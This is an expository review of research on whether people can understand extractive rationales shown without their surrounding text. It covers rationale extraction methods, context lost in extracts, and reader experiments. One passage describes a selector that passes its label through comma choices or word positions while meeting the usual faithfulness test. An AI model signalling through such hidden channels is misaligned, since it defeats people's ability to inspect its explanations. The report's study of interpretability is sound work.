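# Can people understand extractive rationales read on their own? Reading studies and measures of fluency, coherence, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

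## What an extractive rationale is and what it means to understand one

An extractive rationale is a set of words or passages copied from the input of a language-processing model and presented as the reason for the model's output. The usual setting is text classification, where a model might label a film review positive or negative, and the rationale is the handful of words from the review that supposedly account for the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gave the idea the form that most later work follows. In its opening example, a reviewer writes several lines about a beer and gives its look five stars. The rationale for that rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which leaves out the reviewer's comments on aroma and style.

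Whether a person can understand such a snippet is a separate question. If a classifier labels the review "The film is not good" as negative, two possible rationales copied from it are "film good" and "not good". Someone who sees only "not good" would correctly understand that the review is negative, but someone who sees only "film good" would conclude that the reviewer liked the film. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also use the words "not" and "good" to argue that a word's context belongs in the rationale. They add that the context belongs there even when it contains no "not", since a reader needs the neighbouring words to confirm its absence.

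Extractive rationales differ from free-text explanations, in which a person or a model writes new sentences. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, shows one case explained both ways. One sentence describes a race dog running on a track, the other has it running around its yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." An extractive rationale cannot state this fact, because neither sentence contains it. It can only highlight "track" and "yard", and the reader has to make the inference. Wiegreffe and Marasović call free text generally more readable, partly for this reason.

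A heatmap is closer to a rationale, but it scores every word of the input for importance and shows the scores as shades of colour, instead of selecting some words and leaving out the rest. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) claim that such displays require specialised knowledge, while rationales are accessible to anyone who can read. This claim needs evidence from readers.

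Many researchers call extractive rationales "highlights", and work on fact-checking calls them "evidence". The word "rationale" comes from a practice, dating from 2007, in which people marked the passages that supported a label so that programs could learn from the marks. Researchers now use these human rationales mostly to evaluate the rationales that models produce. The *ERASER* benchmark (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) supplies human rationales for seven datasets, and a model's rationale scores well on agreement when it overlaps with what people marked.

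### Two ways of obtaining a rationale

The first way starts from a finished model and scores the words after the prediction. The simplest scoring rule leaves out one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it as

importance of word *i* = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word *i*),

where f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its label y for the input x. Take invented numbers for the running example. If the classifier gives "negative" a confidence of 0.95 on the whole sentence, 0.10 without "not" and 0.60 without "good", then "not" scores 0.85 and "good" scores 0.35. Other rules estimate the same kind of quantity from the model's gradients, or fit a simple model to its behaviour on altered copies of the input.

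Turning word scores into a rationale requires a rule for choosing which words to keep. The most common rule, according to Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) in *UNIREX*, keeps the k per cent of words with the highest scores. At 40 per cent, it selects "not good" from the five-word review. Another rule keeps the k consecutive words with the highest total score. The choice matters to a reader because the highest-scoring words may be far apart in a long text.

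*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) points out that in current networks the internal representation of each word mixes in information from the words around it, so a word's score may partly reflect its neighbours. A high attention weight on "good", for example, may reflect "not good", and a heatmap that colours only "good" would then be misleading.

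The second way builds the selection into the model. In the select-then-predict design of Lei and colleagues, one network (they call it the generator) marks each word of the input with a 1 or a 0, and a second network (the encoder) predicts the label from the words marked 1. For "not good" the marks would be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The two networks train together, and no one shows them a human rationale at any point. What they minimise is

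‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + Ω(z),

where z is the string of marks, enc(z, x) the prediction from the selected words, y the correct answer, and Ω a penalty that grows with the number of selected words and with the number of gaps between them. The first term enforces the demand that the rationale be sufficient, that is, able to replace the full text for the purpose of prediction. The penalty enforces the demands that it be short and coherent, where "coherent" means little more than that the words come in phrases.

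The design worked as intended on beer reviews. When the generator picked about 14 per cent of the words to explain the rating for appearance, 96 per cent of those words came from sentences that annotators had tagged as about appearance. A comparison model that used attention weights reached 81 per cent. This score measures only where the words came from, so scattered adjectives from the right sentence would score as well as a phrase. The evaluation did not include readers.

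Jain and colleagues later simplified the training. Their system, FRESH, scores words with one model, uses the scores to select snippets, and trains a new classifier that receives only those snippets. With 30 per cent of each film review, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. With 20 per cent of each single sentence, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.90. Chan and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy is the standing objection to select-then-predict models. Scoring words after the prediction avoids the loss because it leaves the original model unchanged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as the typical method today, with versions adapted to models that generate text.

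### Faithful, plausible, comprehensible

The select-then-predict design provides a guarantee about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, because the predictor sees only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and list readability as a further quality. This report is concerned with comprehensibility, which is whether a reader can work out what the snippet means and which answer it supports.

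A rationale can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a select-then-predict model might pass "film good" to a predictor that has learned to answer "negative" to that pair. The rationale is faithful, since those two words were the predictor's whole input, but a reader would infer the wrong label from it. Another classifier might call every review with the word "film" negative, while an explanation method displays "not good" as the rationale. Any reader would understand that snippet and find it convincing, but it has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

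Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as a question-answering model gave the same answer. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model, which still had the accompanying paragraph, gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues attribute this result to overconfidence on inputs unlike anything in training, so "did" is poor evidence of what the model used to answer the full question. The example still shows that a model can answer correctly from a fragment that means nothing to a person, so the model's success doesn't tell us whether a reader could answer from the same fragment.

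Even when the predictor receives only the selected snippet, the snippet can convey the label in a way no reader would look for. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes a selector that chooses a label itself and passes it on in code, for example by selecting commas for one class and full stops for another, or words from the start of the text for one class and from the end for the other. To see whether this could happen, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's output from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For the design of Lei and colleagues on film reviews, it guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but it shows that a rationale can meet the usual standard of faithfulness,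 that the predictor saw nothing else, without establishing that the snippet's meaning played any part in the prediction.

Published definitions often don't separate whether an explanation is convincing from whether people understand it. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation plausible if humans can understand and interpret it, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) combines persuasiveness and understandability in one criterion. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), however, asks separately whether an explanation sounds right and whether it is clearly and grammatically written. A reported gain in "plausibility" can therefore mean that readers were convinced, that they understood, or only that the selected words overlapped with a human rationale.

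### The snippet alone and the highlight in context

How easy a rationale is to understand also depends on whether readers can see the rest of the input. A highlight in context marks the chosen words within the full input, while a snippet alone shows only those words. Readers who see only "good" from "The film is not good" would probably think the sentence is positive, whereas readers who see "good" highlighted in the full sentence can also see the "not" before it.

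The two displays suit different uses. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish reading a highlight as evidence supporting a decision made on the whole text from reading it as a summary that should contain enough to decide from. Only a summary has to make sense without the surrounding text. Jain and colleagues have this use in mind when they suggest that people who must label many long documents could save time by seeing only the extracted snippets.

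Annotators mark human rationales with the whole document in front of them, so the passages they choose only need to make sense in context. High agreement with these rationales is therefore weak evidence that a snippet will make sense on its own.

### The assumption that shorter is clearer

Lei and colleagues were open about what they took for granted. A rationale, they wrote, must consist of interpretable words and must suffice for the prediction; then: "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable". Everything after that sentence optimises sufficiency under a limit on length. Vafa and colleagues made the same move five years later, on the ground that "the smaller the rationale, the easier it is to interpret", and built it into their definition. For them the best rationale is the smallest set of words S from which the model still gives its original output:

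minimise |S| subject to argmax p(y′ | S) = y.

A rationale can be too long. The full text is always sufficient but explains nothing, and few people want to read half a page to learn why a program gave three stars, so a method has to favour shorter rationales to some degree. But a shorter rationale isn't always easier to understand. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, a language model produces the word "constitutionality" in a news sentence about a failed challenge to the death penalty, and the rationale is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". Those words make the topic clear but leave out "rejected", so a reader can't tell what the court did.

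Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, observed that no study with human readers had validated the assumption that shorter rationales are easier to understand. In one of their examples, a model selects "life-affirming" from a review but omits the "not" that negates it. Length also cannot distinguish "film good" from "not good" in the running example, since both are two words long. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still introduces the penalty on long and fragmented selections as the way to make rationales "human-intelligible".

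Several kinds of evidence help test the assumption. Close reading of individual snippets shows what is lost when the surrounding text is cut, but not how often the loss matters. Experiments that ask people to guess the label from a snippet alone measure sufficiency for a reader. They need a baseline of randomly chosen snippets of equal length, because in some texts almost any passage reveals the label. Reader ratings record how easy a snippet feels, but a snippet like "film good" can feel easy and still mislead. Fluency or coherence scores computed from the text take little effort to produce, but they can replace reader ratings only to the extent that they agree with them. Work on training extractors shows whether a model can learn to choose readable passages and how much accuracy it loses by doing so. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the model track its confidence when it receives only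 the rationale or everything except the rationale, so they don't involve a reader. Comparisons with highlights in context and with rewritten explanations can show whether a reader's trouble comes from the choice of words or from the missing text around them. Most of the reading experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, which limits their conclusions about models more than those about readers.

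## What is lost when a passage is cut out of its text

Cutting a passage out of a text can leave behind a word that the rest of a sentence depends on, or something in an earlier sentence that the passage refers back to. Examples of both come from published rationales and from extractive summaries, which a program makes by copying sentences or clauses out of an article. Unlike rationales, these summaries don't support a label, but they are copied from a text in the same way, and researchers have counted their defects.

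### Damage inside the sentence

Shen and colleagues describe a film review from which a model selected the word "life-affirming" but left out the "not" before it. They report that the review was positive and that the model labelled it correctly from 20 per cent of the text. A reader who saw only "life-affirming" would therefore probably guess the right label, but would believe that the reviewer had praised the film for a quality the reviewer said it lacked. A test that asks only for the label would count this as a success. Shen and colleagues trace the error to earlier select-then-predict models commonly choosing each word separately, so that nothing ties "not" to the adjective after it.

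A cut can also remove who did what to whom. *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* (Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2023) includes models that predict the crime from the facts of a criminal case. The words "he stole the mobile phone" would be a good rationale for theft. But in one case the selector left out the clause "he stole a VIVO X9" (a phone), and the predictor gave the correct crime a low probability. That clause contains the actor, the act and the object, and a reader without it would have to guess the crime from the remaining circumstances. The low probability was at least some sign of a problem, whereas there was no such sign in the "life-affirming" example.

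Missing clauses can be harder to spot, because what remains may still be a grammatical sentence. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) discusses a CNN article about quintuplets in the Busby family of Houston. One program copied the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets" but left out the ending, "born in the U.S." Zhang and colleagues note that without this ending, people may think the girls were the first anywhere. The program also cut the start of the sentence, "Early news reports said". In the next sentence, CNN corrects those reports by noting that another family had quintuplet girls in San Antonio in 1959. The extract therefore presents as fact a claim that CNN repeated in order to correct it.

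### Damage between sentences

A passage cut out of its text most often loses the words its pronouns refer to. Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, mark the separate facts in a paragraph about a Canadian newspaper. One marked span, "It is published by Sun Media", is a complete sentence, but a person who sees nothing else can't tell what "It" is. A rewritten version of the same fact, shown beside the span, begins with "The Ottawa Sun".

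Readers can tell that something is missing when a pronoun has no referent, but not when it seems to refer to the wrong thing. Another article in the study by Zhang and colleagues is about a North Korean ship that Mexico had detained. In the extract, the sentence "They will soon be sent back to North Korea" follows two sentences about the vessel and its crew. In the article, "they" meant only the 33 crew members, but someone reading the extract could easily conclude that the ship was being sent back too.

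Words that link sentences cause the same two problems. A CNN article about Mount Everest begins by explaining that most climbers don't reach the summit. It continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence starts with "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect the waste. One program began its summary at "But they do leave their trash", so the reader can't tell who "they" are or what the "But" contrasts with. Another kept the sentence about the failed climbs, left out the two about trash, and continued with "That's why", so the army team seems to be responding to the failures.

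A third program, which copied clauses instead of sentences, placed "to clean up the trash" after "More than 200 climbers have died", though those climbers died trying to reach the summit. Readers can misread a rationale made of scattered phrases in the same way if the display doesn't mark the gaps between them.

Selecting only whole sentences would prevent some of these errors. A sentence normally contains its verb, the verb's subject and object, and any "not" that applies to it, so copying the whole sentence keeps them together. Zhang and colleagues accordingly argue that errors in extractive summaries can arise only across the copied units, not within them. But copying a whole sentence can still separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. People write "it" or "their" because the reader has already met the name, often in an earlier sentence, and grammar doesn't require them to repeat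 it.

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", from a Wikipedia page on Croatia's record in the football World Cup. The sentence is well formed, but on its own it identifies neither the team nor the competition. A program that looked only for pronouns would notice from "Their" that the team is missing, but it would miss the competition because no pronoun refers to it.

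### How often whole sentences fail to stand alone

Choi and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they would make sense without their context. They counted a rewritten sentence as valid if people could interpret it on its own and it was true under exactly the same conditions as the original in context. This standard deliberately excludes what a sentence only implies. For example, if someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the answer that its best result was reaching the 2018 final implies that it hasn't. That implication can disappear when the question is removed, but the study doesn't count this as a loss because annotators didn't have to restore it.

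The annotators first decided whether each sentence could stand alone as written, could do so after small edits, or could not be fixed by small edits. Of the 11,290 sentences in the main set, 31 per cent could stand alone as written, 60 per cent needed small edits and 9 per cent could not be fixed that way. In a further set of 1,945 sentences, each judged by five people, only 21 per cent could stand alone as written. Choi and colleagues suspect that a change in the annotation software explains the difference.

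The annotators' repairs show what was missing. They replaced a pronoun or vague phrase with a name ("She" became "Cynthia Nixon"), completed a partial name, or deleted a linking phrase such as "For instance". They also added words to specify a noun, so that "all fights" became all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, or to give context for the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". They could also add background, such as who Charles Darwin was, but this was optional. Of 200 sentences that the researchers analysed by hand, 3.5 per cent had a linking phrase deleted, 7 per cent had context added for the whole sentence, and 10 per cent had optional background added.

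People often disagreed about whether a sentence stood alone. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.51 among experts and 0.30 among the hired annotators, some of whom interpreted "stand alone" loosely. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that most of the sentences needed repair.

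How far this finding applies to rationales depends on the texts. Choi and colleagues left out the first sentence of every page, which usually names its subject, so their sample probably looks worse than Wikipedia as a whole. But they chose Wikipedia because sentences from news and literature were much harder to repair in a pilot study. Film reviews and court records, from which many rationales come, may well be harder too. Annotators in the pilot also reported that 10 to 20 per cent of the examples required the full document. In such cases, showing one more sentence on either side of a snippet might not help.

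Zhang and colleagues had 16 programs summarise each of 100 news articles by extracting text, then checked the 1,600 summaries for five types of defect. They found at least one type in 484 summaries (30.3 per cent), and some had more than one.

| Defect | What it means | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun, or a phrase like "the man", has no clear referent | 15.4% |
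| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a clause lacks the text it needs to connect to | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The choice of passages gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or phrase appears to refer to something other than it did in the article | 3.9% |
| Incorrect discourse | Two passages appear to have a connection that they didn't have in the article | 1.1% |

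"Other misleading information" covers cases in which no single sentence is misleading on its own. One article describes a steak-eating contest that a 124-pound woman won against teams of football players and wrestlers. A program copied three sentences from it, one introducing the footballers and wrestlers, one stating that the contest "wasn't even close", and one about 13 pounds of steak. Readers of these sentences may well think that the big men won.

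Two of four annotators judged each summary, and the four included two of the researchers. They settled disagreements about pronouns and connections by discussion, so the study gives no agreement score for these defects. They didn't have to agree about misleading information. At least one annotator objected to 149 summaries as misleading, but Zhang and colleagues counted only the 79 that both annotators objected to.

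The defect rate depended heavily on how a program chose its text. Taking the first three sentences of the article produced an average of 0.05 types of defect per summary, since those sentences follow one another and usually introduce the people they mention. A program that picked the sentences that best matched a human-written summary averaged 0.63, because it often took sentences from the middle of the article. A version that picked clauses instead of sentences averaged 1.04. Rationales are more like the last two, since models select text for its information, regardless of its position, and often in pieces shorter than a sentence.

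### Passages that current language models select

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both since superseded, could mostly quote evidence from a document reliably. But accurate copying doesn't prevent the losses described so far, which all occurred in extracts that were copied correctly.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for missing context in snippets from two systems that search the web and write reports with citations. They found it in 3.8 per cent of 189 snippets from Nvidia's AI-Q, where a search service supplies them, and in 6.4 per cent of 110 snippets from MS-Agent, where the small model GPT-5 nano picks them. These rates are far below the 30 per cent that Zhang and colleagues found, but the test may explain much of the gap. A language model judged whether the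 source document supported the whole snippet, so "It is published by Sun Media" would pass if it came from a page about the Ottawa Sun, even though the snippet doesn't say what "it" is.

In the older study, only the two "incorrect" defects make a summary conflict with its source, and they affected at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or 5 per cent. An appendix to the newer paper instead describes the check on snippets as a test of whether the text appears word for word in the source. Such a test would detect only miscopying. People checked the method on sentences that AI-Q had written, not on snippets. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that few snippets lack context.

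A quotation can also leave out some of the evidence for the claim it is meant to support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines answers to clinical questions in which models back each claim with verbatim quotes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the quotes fully supported 37.1 per cent of the claims. Another language model then searched the sections Opus had read for the missing evidence, and adding what it found raised the figure to 85.1 per cent. These figures measure whether quotes prove a claim, not whether a reader can follow them, but selecting too little text can cause either problem.

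Models also differ in how much text they include. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), several models picked evidence for claims from scientific papers, and they usually agreed on the core passage but not on how much of the surrounding text to take. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) compares models' selections with those of two annotators on 186 samples. In some comparisons, the models matched the annotators better than the annotators matched each other, but these comparisons count only the samples for which a model produced usable output. As with human rationales, such agreement is weak evidence that a selection makes sense on its own.

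In *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with a background in fact-checking rated 200 statements that the model Qwen3-235B had drawn from fact-checking articles, on a scale from 1 (incomplete) to 3 (complete without context). They agreed on 87 per cent of the statements in one half of the sample and 83.5 per cent in the other, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.255 and 0.474. Alpha was low in the first half because most ratings were 3, so high agreement was likely by chance alone.

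But the model had rewritten these statements to stand alone, and nobody rated the original sentences. The study therefore shows that a current model can often produce self-contained statements, but not how often the original sentences needed rewriting.

### Defects that readers can get past

A reader may still understand a snippet that has a defect, depending on what they have to work out from it. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", from the beer review in the paper by Lei and colleagues, has no subject or verb, but it is clear to anyone who knows that it explains a rating for a beer's appearance. In "he stole a VIVO X9", the pronoun has no referent, but nobody needs the man's name to recognise a theft.

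Annotators counted some defects that would confuse few readers. Zhang and colleagues mark "its" as ambiguous in an extract that mentions a California regulator and the energy company PG&E, then continues, "According to its website, PG&E has 5.4 million electric customers". The website could be the regulator's, but most people would assume it is PG&E's.

Choi and colleagues showed readers a question with two versions of the answer, the original Wikipedia sentence and a version edited to stand alone. For all 150 questions, annotators had judged that the original needed editing. Readers preferred the edited version in 730 of 1,520 ratings and the original in 426, and expressed no preference in the other 364. The original therefore did at least as well as the edited version in just over half of the ratings.

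Readers could often get what the sentence lacked from the question. People who had just read a question about when "The Rising of the Moon" was written knew which song "The ballad has been in circulation since circa 1865" referred to, and for this question they tended to prefer the unedited text. A label shown next to a rationale may help readers in a similar way. However, Choi and colleagues collected preference ratings and didn't test what people had understood.

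Readers can also misunderstand an extract without noticing anything wrong with it. Annotators could detect the false link between the dead climbers and the trash because they could compare the extract with the article. Someone who sees only the extract can't make that comparison, and has no reason to question the claim that the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets.

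## Experiments in which people guess the label from the snippet alone

Experimenters measure sufficiency for a reader by hiding the rest of the text and asking for the label. Asking people whether they understood the snippet is not enough, because those who misread it often don't realise it.

The share of correct guesses is hard to interpret without two comparison groups. Some participants should read the full text, because people make mistakes even then and their score shows how well anyone can do. Others should read random text of the same length as the rationale. Shen and colleagues found that people who saw a random tenth of a film review guessed its sentiment correctly 63 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50 per cent. A rationale of that length has to beat 63 per cent before anyone can credit the extractor.

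The experimenter has to decide whether to score guesses against the true label or the model's label. Many studies avoid this choice by using only texts that the model labelled correctly.

People can also guess the label by luck, so Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, asked two questions. People first guessed whether a review of a beer's appearance was positive or negative, then said whether they had enough clues or had guessed at random. The researchers also reversed the usual design, hiding the rationale and showing the rest of the review, because a thorough extractor should leave few clues there. When the hidden rationales came from an extractor designed by Lei and colleagues, people guessed 63.5 per cent of the labels correctly and reported too few clues in 43.5 per cent of cases. For a new extractor, the figures were 58.0 and 54.0 per cent.

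These scores imply that the guesses people called random were right about 56 per cent of the time for the older design and 51 per cent for the new one, so people were fairly good at recognising when a snippet gave them no clue. It is harder to notice that a snippet like "film good" is misleading, because it seems to contain a clue.

### Words that are enough for a model but not for a reader

Feng and colleagues developed their word-deletion procedure to expose a weakness in models. They tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest version of each input that kept the model's answer. Vafa and colleagues later defined the best rationale in a similar way, so the experiment with readers also shows how people interpret text chosen this way.

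One example uses a paragraph about two Super Bowl teams. The Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word the procedure deletes is "Broncos". A reader can no longer tell which team the question is about. The model still picks out "Stanford University", and its confidence hardly changes, going from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. After four more deletions the question is "Where did practice Super?", and the model gives the same answer with confidences of 0.93 and 0.90.

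Feng and colleagues tested people on 200 examples from each of three tasks, all of which the model had answered correctly. In SQuAD, people answer a question about a paragraph. In SNLI, they read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In VQA, they answer a question about a picture. One group of crowd workers saw the original inputs and another saw the reduced ones, which averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words.

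The procedure shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. Readers still saw the paragraph, the first sentence or the picture, so they had more information than someone who sees only a snippet.

| Task | People's score, original | People's score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
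| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and the other figures are percentages. People's scores on the two question-answering tasks fell by 49 and 36 points, while the model's answers stayed the same by design.

The SNLI results vary more by label. The score for neutral pairs barely changed, perhaps because people who see only one or two words tend to answer "neutral". That would also help explain why the score for entailment fell below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The score for contradiction fell less, and a single word can sometimes be enough to identify one. For example, "sleeping" contradicts a sentence about people dancing. The simple average over the three labels fell from 69 to 47 per cent, so the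 fragments still carried some information.

The last column comes from a different test, in which workers saw the original input with two shortened versions and chose the one they preferred. The procedure had reduced one version, and a program had deleted random words from the other until it was equally short. Feng and colleagues describe the choices as almost fifty-fifty, which fits three of the five rows, but workers leaned towards the reduced version in VQA and towards the random one for entailment. Nobody tried to answer from the randomly shortened inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have scored worse with them.

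### Overconfidence and an attempt to correct it

Feng and colleagues attribute the gap between model and reader to overconfidence. Training uses only complete questions, and the model learns to give one answer a high probability. It isn't trained to lower that probability when a question no longer makes sense. So its confidence stays high after "Broncos" is removed, and the procedure counts the word as unimportant.

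On this view, the importance score is correct and the fault is in the model. A heatmap that left "Broncos" unmarked would accurately show that the model wasn't relying on that word, but it would be useless to a reader who wanted to know which team the question was about.

Other findings in the paper complicate the explanation. Versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training produced similar fragments, so training for too long is not the cause. The researchers also gave 50 fragments for each SNLI label to a second model with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. The fragments may therefore contain patterns that different models learn from the same data but people don't know about. Earlier research had found that a model can often predict the SNLI label from the second sentence alone.

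To correct the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues trained the models further on their own fragments. The training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where the first sum covers ordinary examples x with their correct answers y, and the second covers reduced fragments x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and λ sets how much the second sum counts. The model thus learns to be right about complete inputs and unsure about fragments.

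The models' accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, for example. The procedure now stopped earlier, because the models changed their answers sooner. The average SQuAD fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The question about what Tesla did with Astor's money, previously reduced to a single word, was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?".

Readers scored higher with the new fragments on both question-answering tasks, rising from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI, their scores rose slightly for entailment (27.66 to 32.37) and contradiction (60.60 to 63.90) but fell for neutral pairs (52.66 to 50.50).

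Some of this improvement may come from the fragments being longer. The preference test controls for length, since the researchers made new random versions as long as the new fragments. Workers now chose the SQuAD fragments over random ones 62.75 per cent of the time, up from 53.70. The preference also rose for all three SNLI labels but stayed at about 62 per cent for VQA. So in most of the tests, the training probably led to better-chosen words as well as more of them. But people still scored 29 points lower on SQuAD with the fragments than with the full question, even though the model gave the same answer to both.

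### How much of a text a reader needs

Few systems would show a user only one or two words as an explanation. Shen and colleagues tested more typical lengths with LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model they built to extract any chosen share of a text, which tends to select adjacent words. They took 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly and extracted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of each. For each length, they also made a random extract with the same number of words in about as many separate pieces.

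Someone who saw several versions of the same review would gradually learn most of its words. To prevent this, the researchers divided 200 crowd workers into ten groups and gave each group only one version of any review. They also replaced the hidden passages with dots of random length to hide how long the review was. In the end, 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 planned assignments, each with five reviews.

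When the snippets were 10 per cent of the review's length, people guessed the sentiment correctly 61 per cent of the time from the rationales and 63 per cent of the time from random text. They weren't more confident with the rationales either. At greater lengths the rationales were more useful than random text, judging by the F1 scores for each label. F1 combines how often people were right when they gave a label with the share of reviews with that label that they identified.

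| Share of the review shown | Negative: rationale | Negative: random | Positive: rationale | Positive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that readers have most of what they need to guess the label at around 40 per cent of the text, whereas most earlier work on the same reviews extracted 10 to 30 per cent. Scores levelled off for negative reviews but were still rising at 50 per cent for positive ones. Nobody in the study read the complete reviews, so it's also unclear how close scores at 40 per cent came to what readers could achieve with the full text.

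### Whether the shortest rationales were worse than random text

At 10 per cent length, readers scored two points lower with LimitedInk's rationales than with random text. Based on the completed assignments, each kind of text received about 585 answers at that length, and with that many, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of two or three points in either direction. The data are therefore good evidence that LimitedInk's shortest rationales gave readers no large advantage over random text, but they do little to show that the rationales were worse.

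Shen and colleagues do report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but it is a difference in how often people answered "negative", not in how often they were right. They coded "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2 and compared the average answer, which was 1.24 for rationales and 1.32 for random text. If half the reviews are positive, people who call every review positive and people who call every review negative will both be right half the time, but their average answers will be 1 and 2.

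The reported standard deviations, 0.71 for rationales and 0.54 for random text, are also impossible under that coding. If every answer is 1 or 2, the standard deviation can't be more than about 0.5, and an average of 1.24 would make it about 0.43. Either the reported figures contain an error or some answers had a third code.

The researchers plausibly used a third code, because the workers' screen offered a third answer, "It's an Empty Input", for reviews that a processing error had left blank. If they coded this answer as 0, the published averages and deviations would mean that workers chose it for about 16 per cent of the rationales and 4 per cent of the random texts. If they also counted it as a wrong guess, people who named a sentiment would have been right about 73 per cent of the time with rationales and 65 per cent with random text. The headline result would then be reversed for those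 readers, and the main problem with the shortest rationales would be that many of them looked empty. Confirming this would require the workers' individual answers.

The study also used only one dataset and one extractor, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers tend to express their opinion throughout a review, which makes random text an unusually strong baseline.

### Short snippets from which people guess well

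In several other experiments, people did well with far less than 10 per cent of a text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, showed crowd workers ten key words from each of 500 film reviews, drawn from a dataset where reviews averaged 231 words. The workers' guesses matched the model's label 84.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 77.4 per cent when they saw one complete sentence instead, chosen to explain a different model. In an earlier study, people who read the full reviews had reached 83.3 per cent.

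Chen and colleagues did not show that ten words are as good as a whole review. They left out the reviews that people judged neutral from the key words, which are the cases where the words failed to convey a sentiment. They also had no group reading ten random words.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) shows how much the neutral answers matter. In its test, 30 students judged 50 film reviews from ten words each. Three methods chose the words: a new one called AIM; L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues; and LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text.

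| Method | Correct, neutral answers left out | Neutral answers | Correct, neutral answers counted as failures (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | 83% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | 73% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | 68% |

LIME has slightly higher published accuracy than L2X, but lower accuracy when neutral answers are included. Even then, people named the right sentiment for at least two thirds of the reviews.

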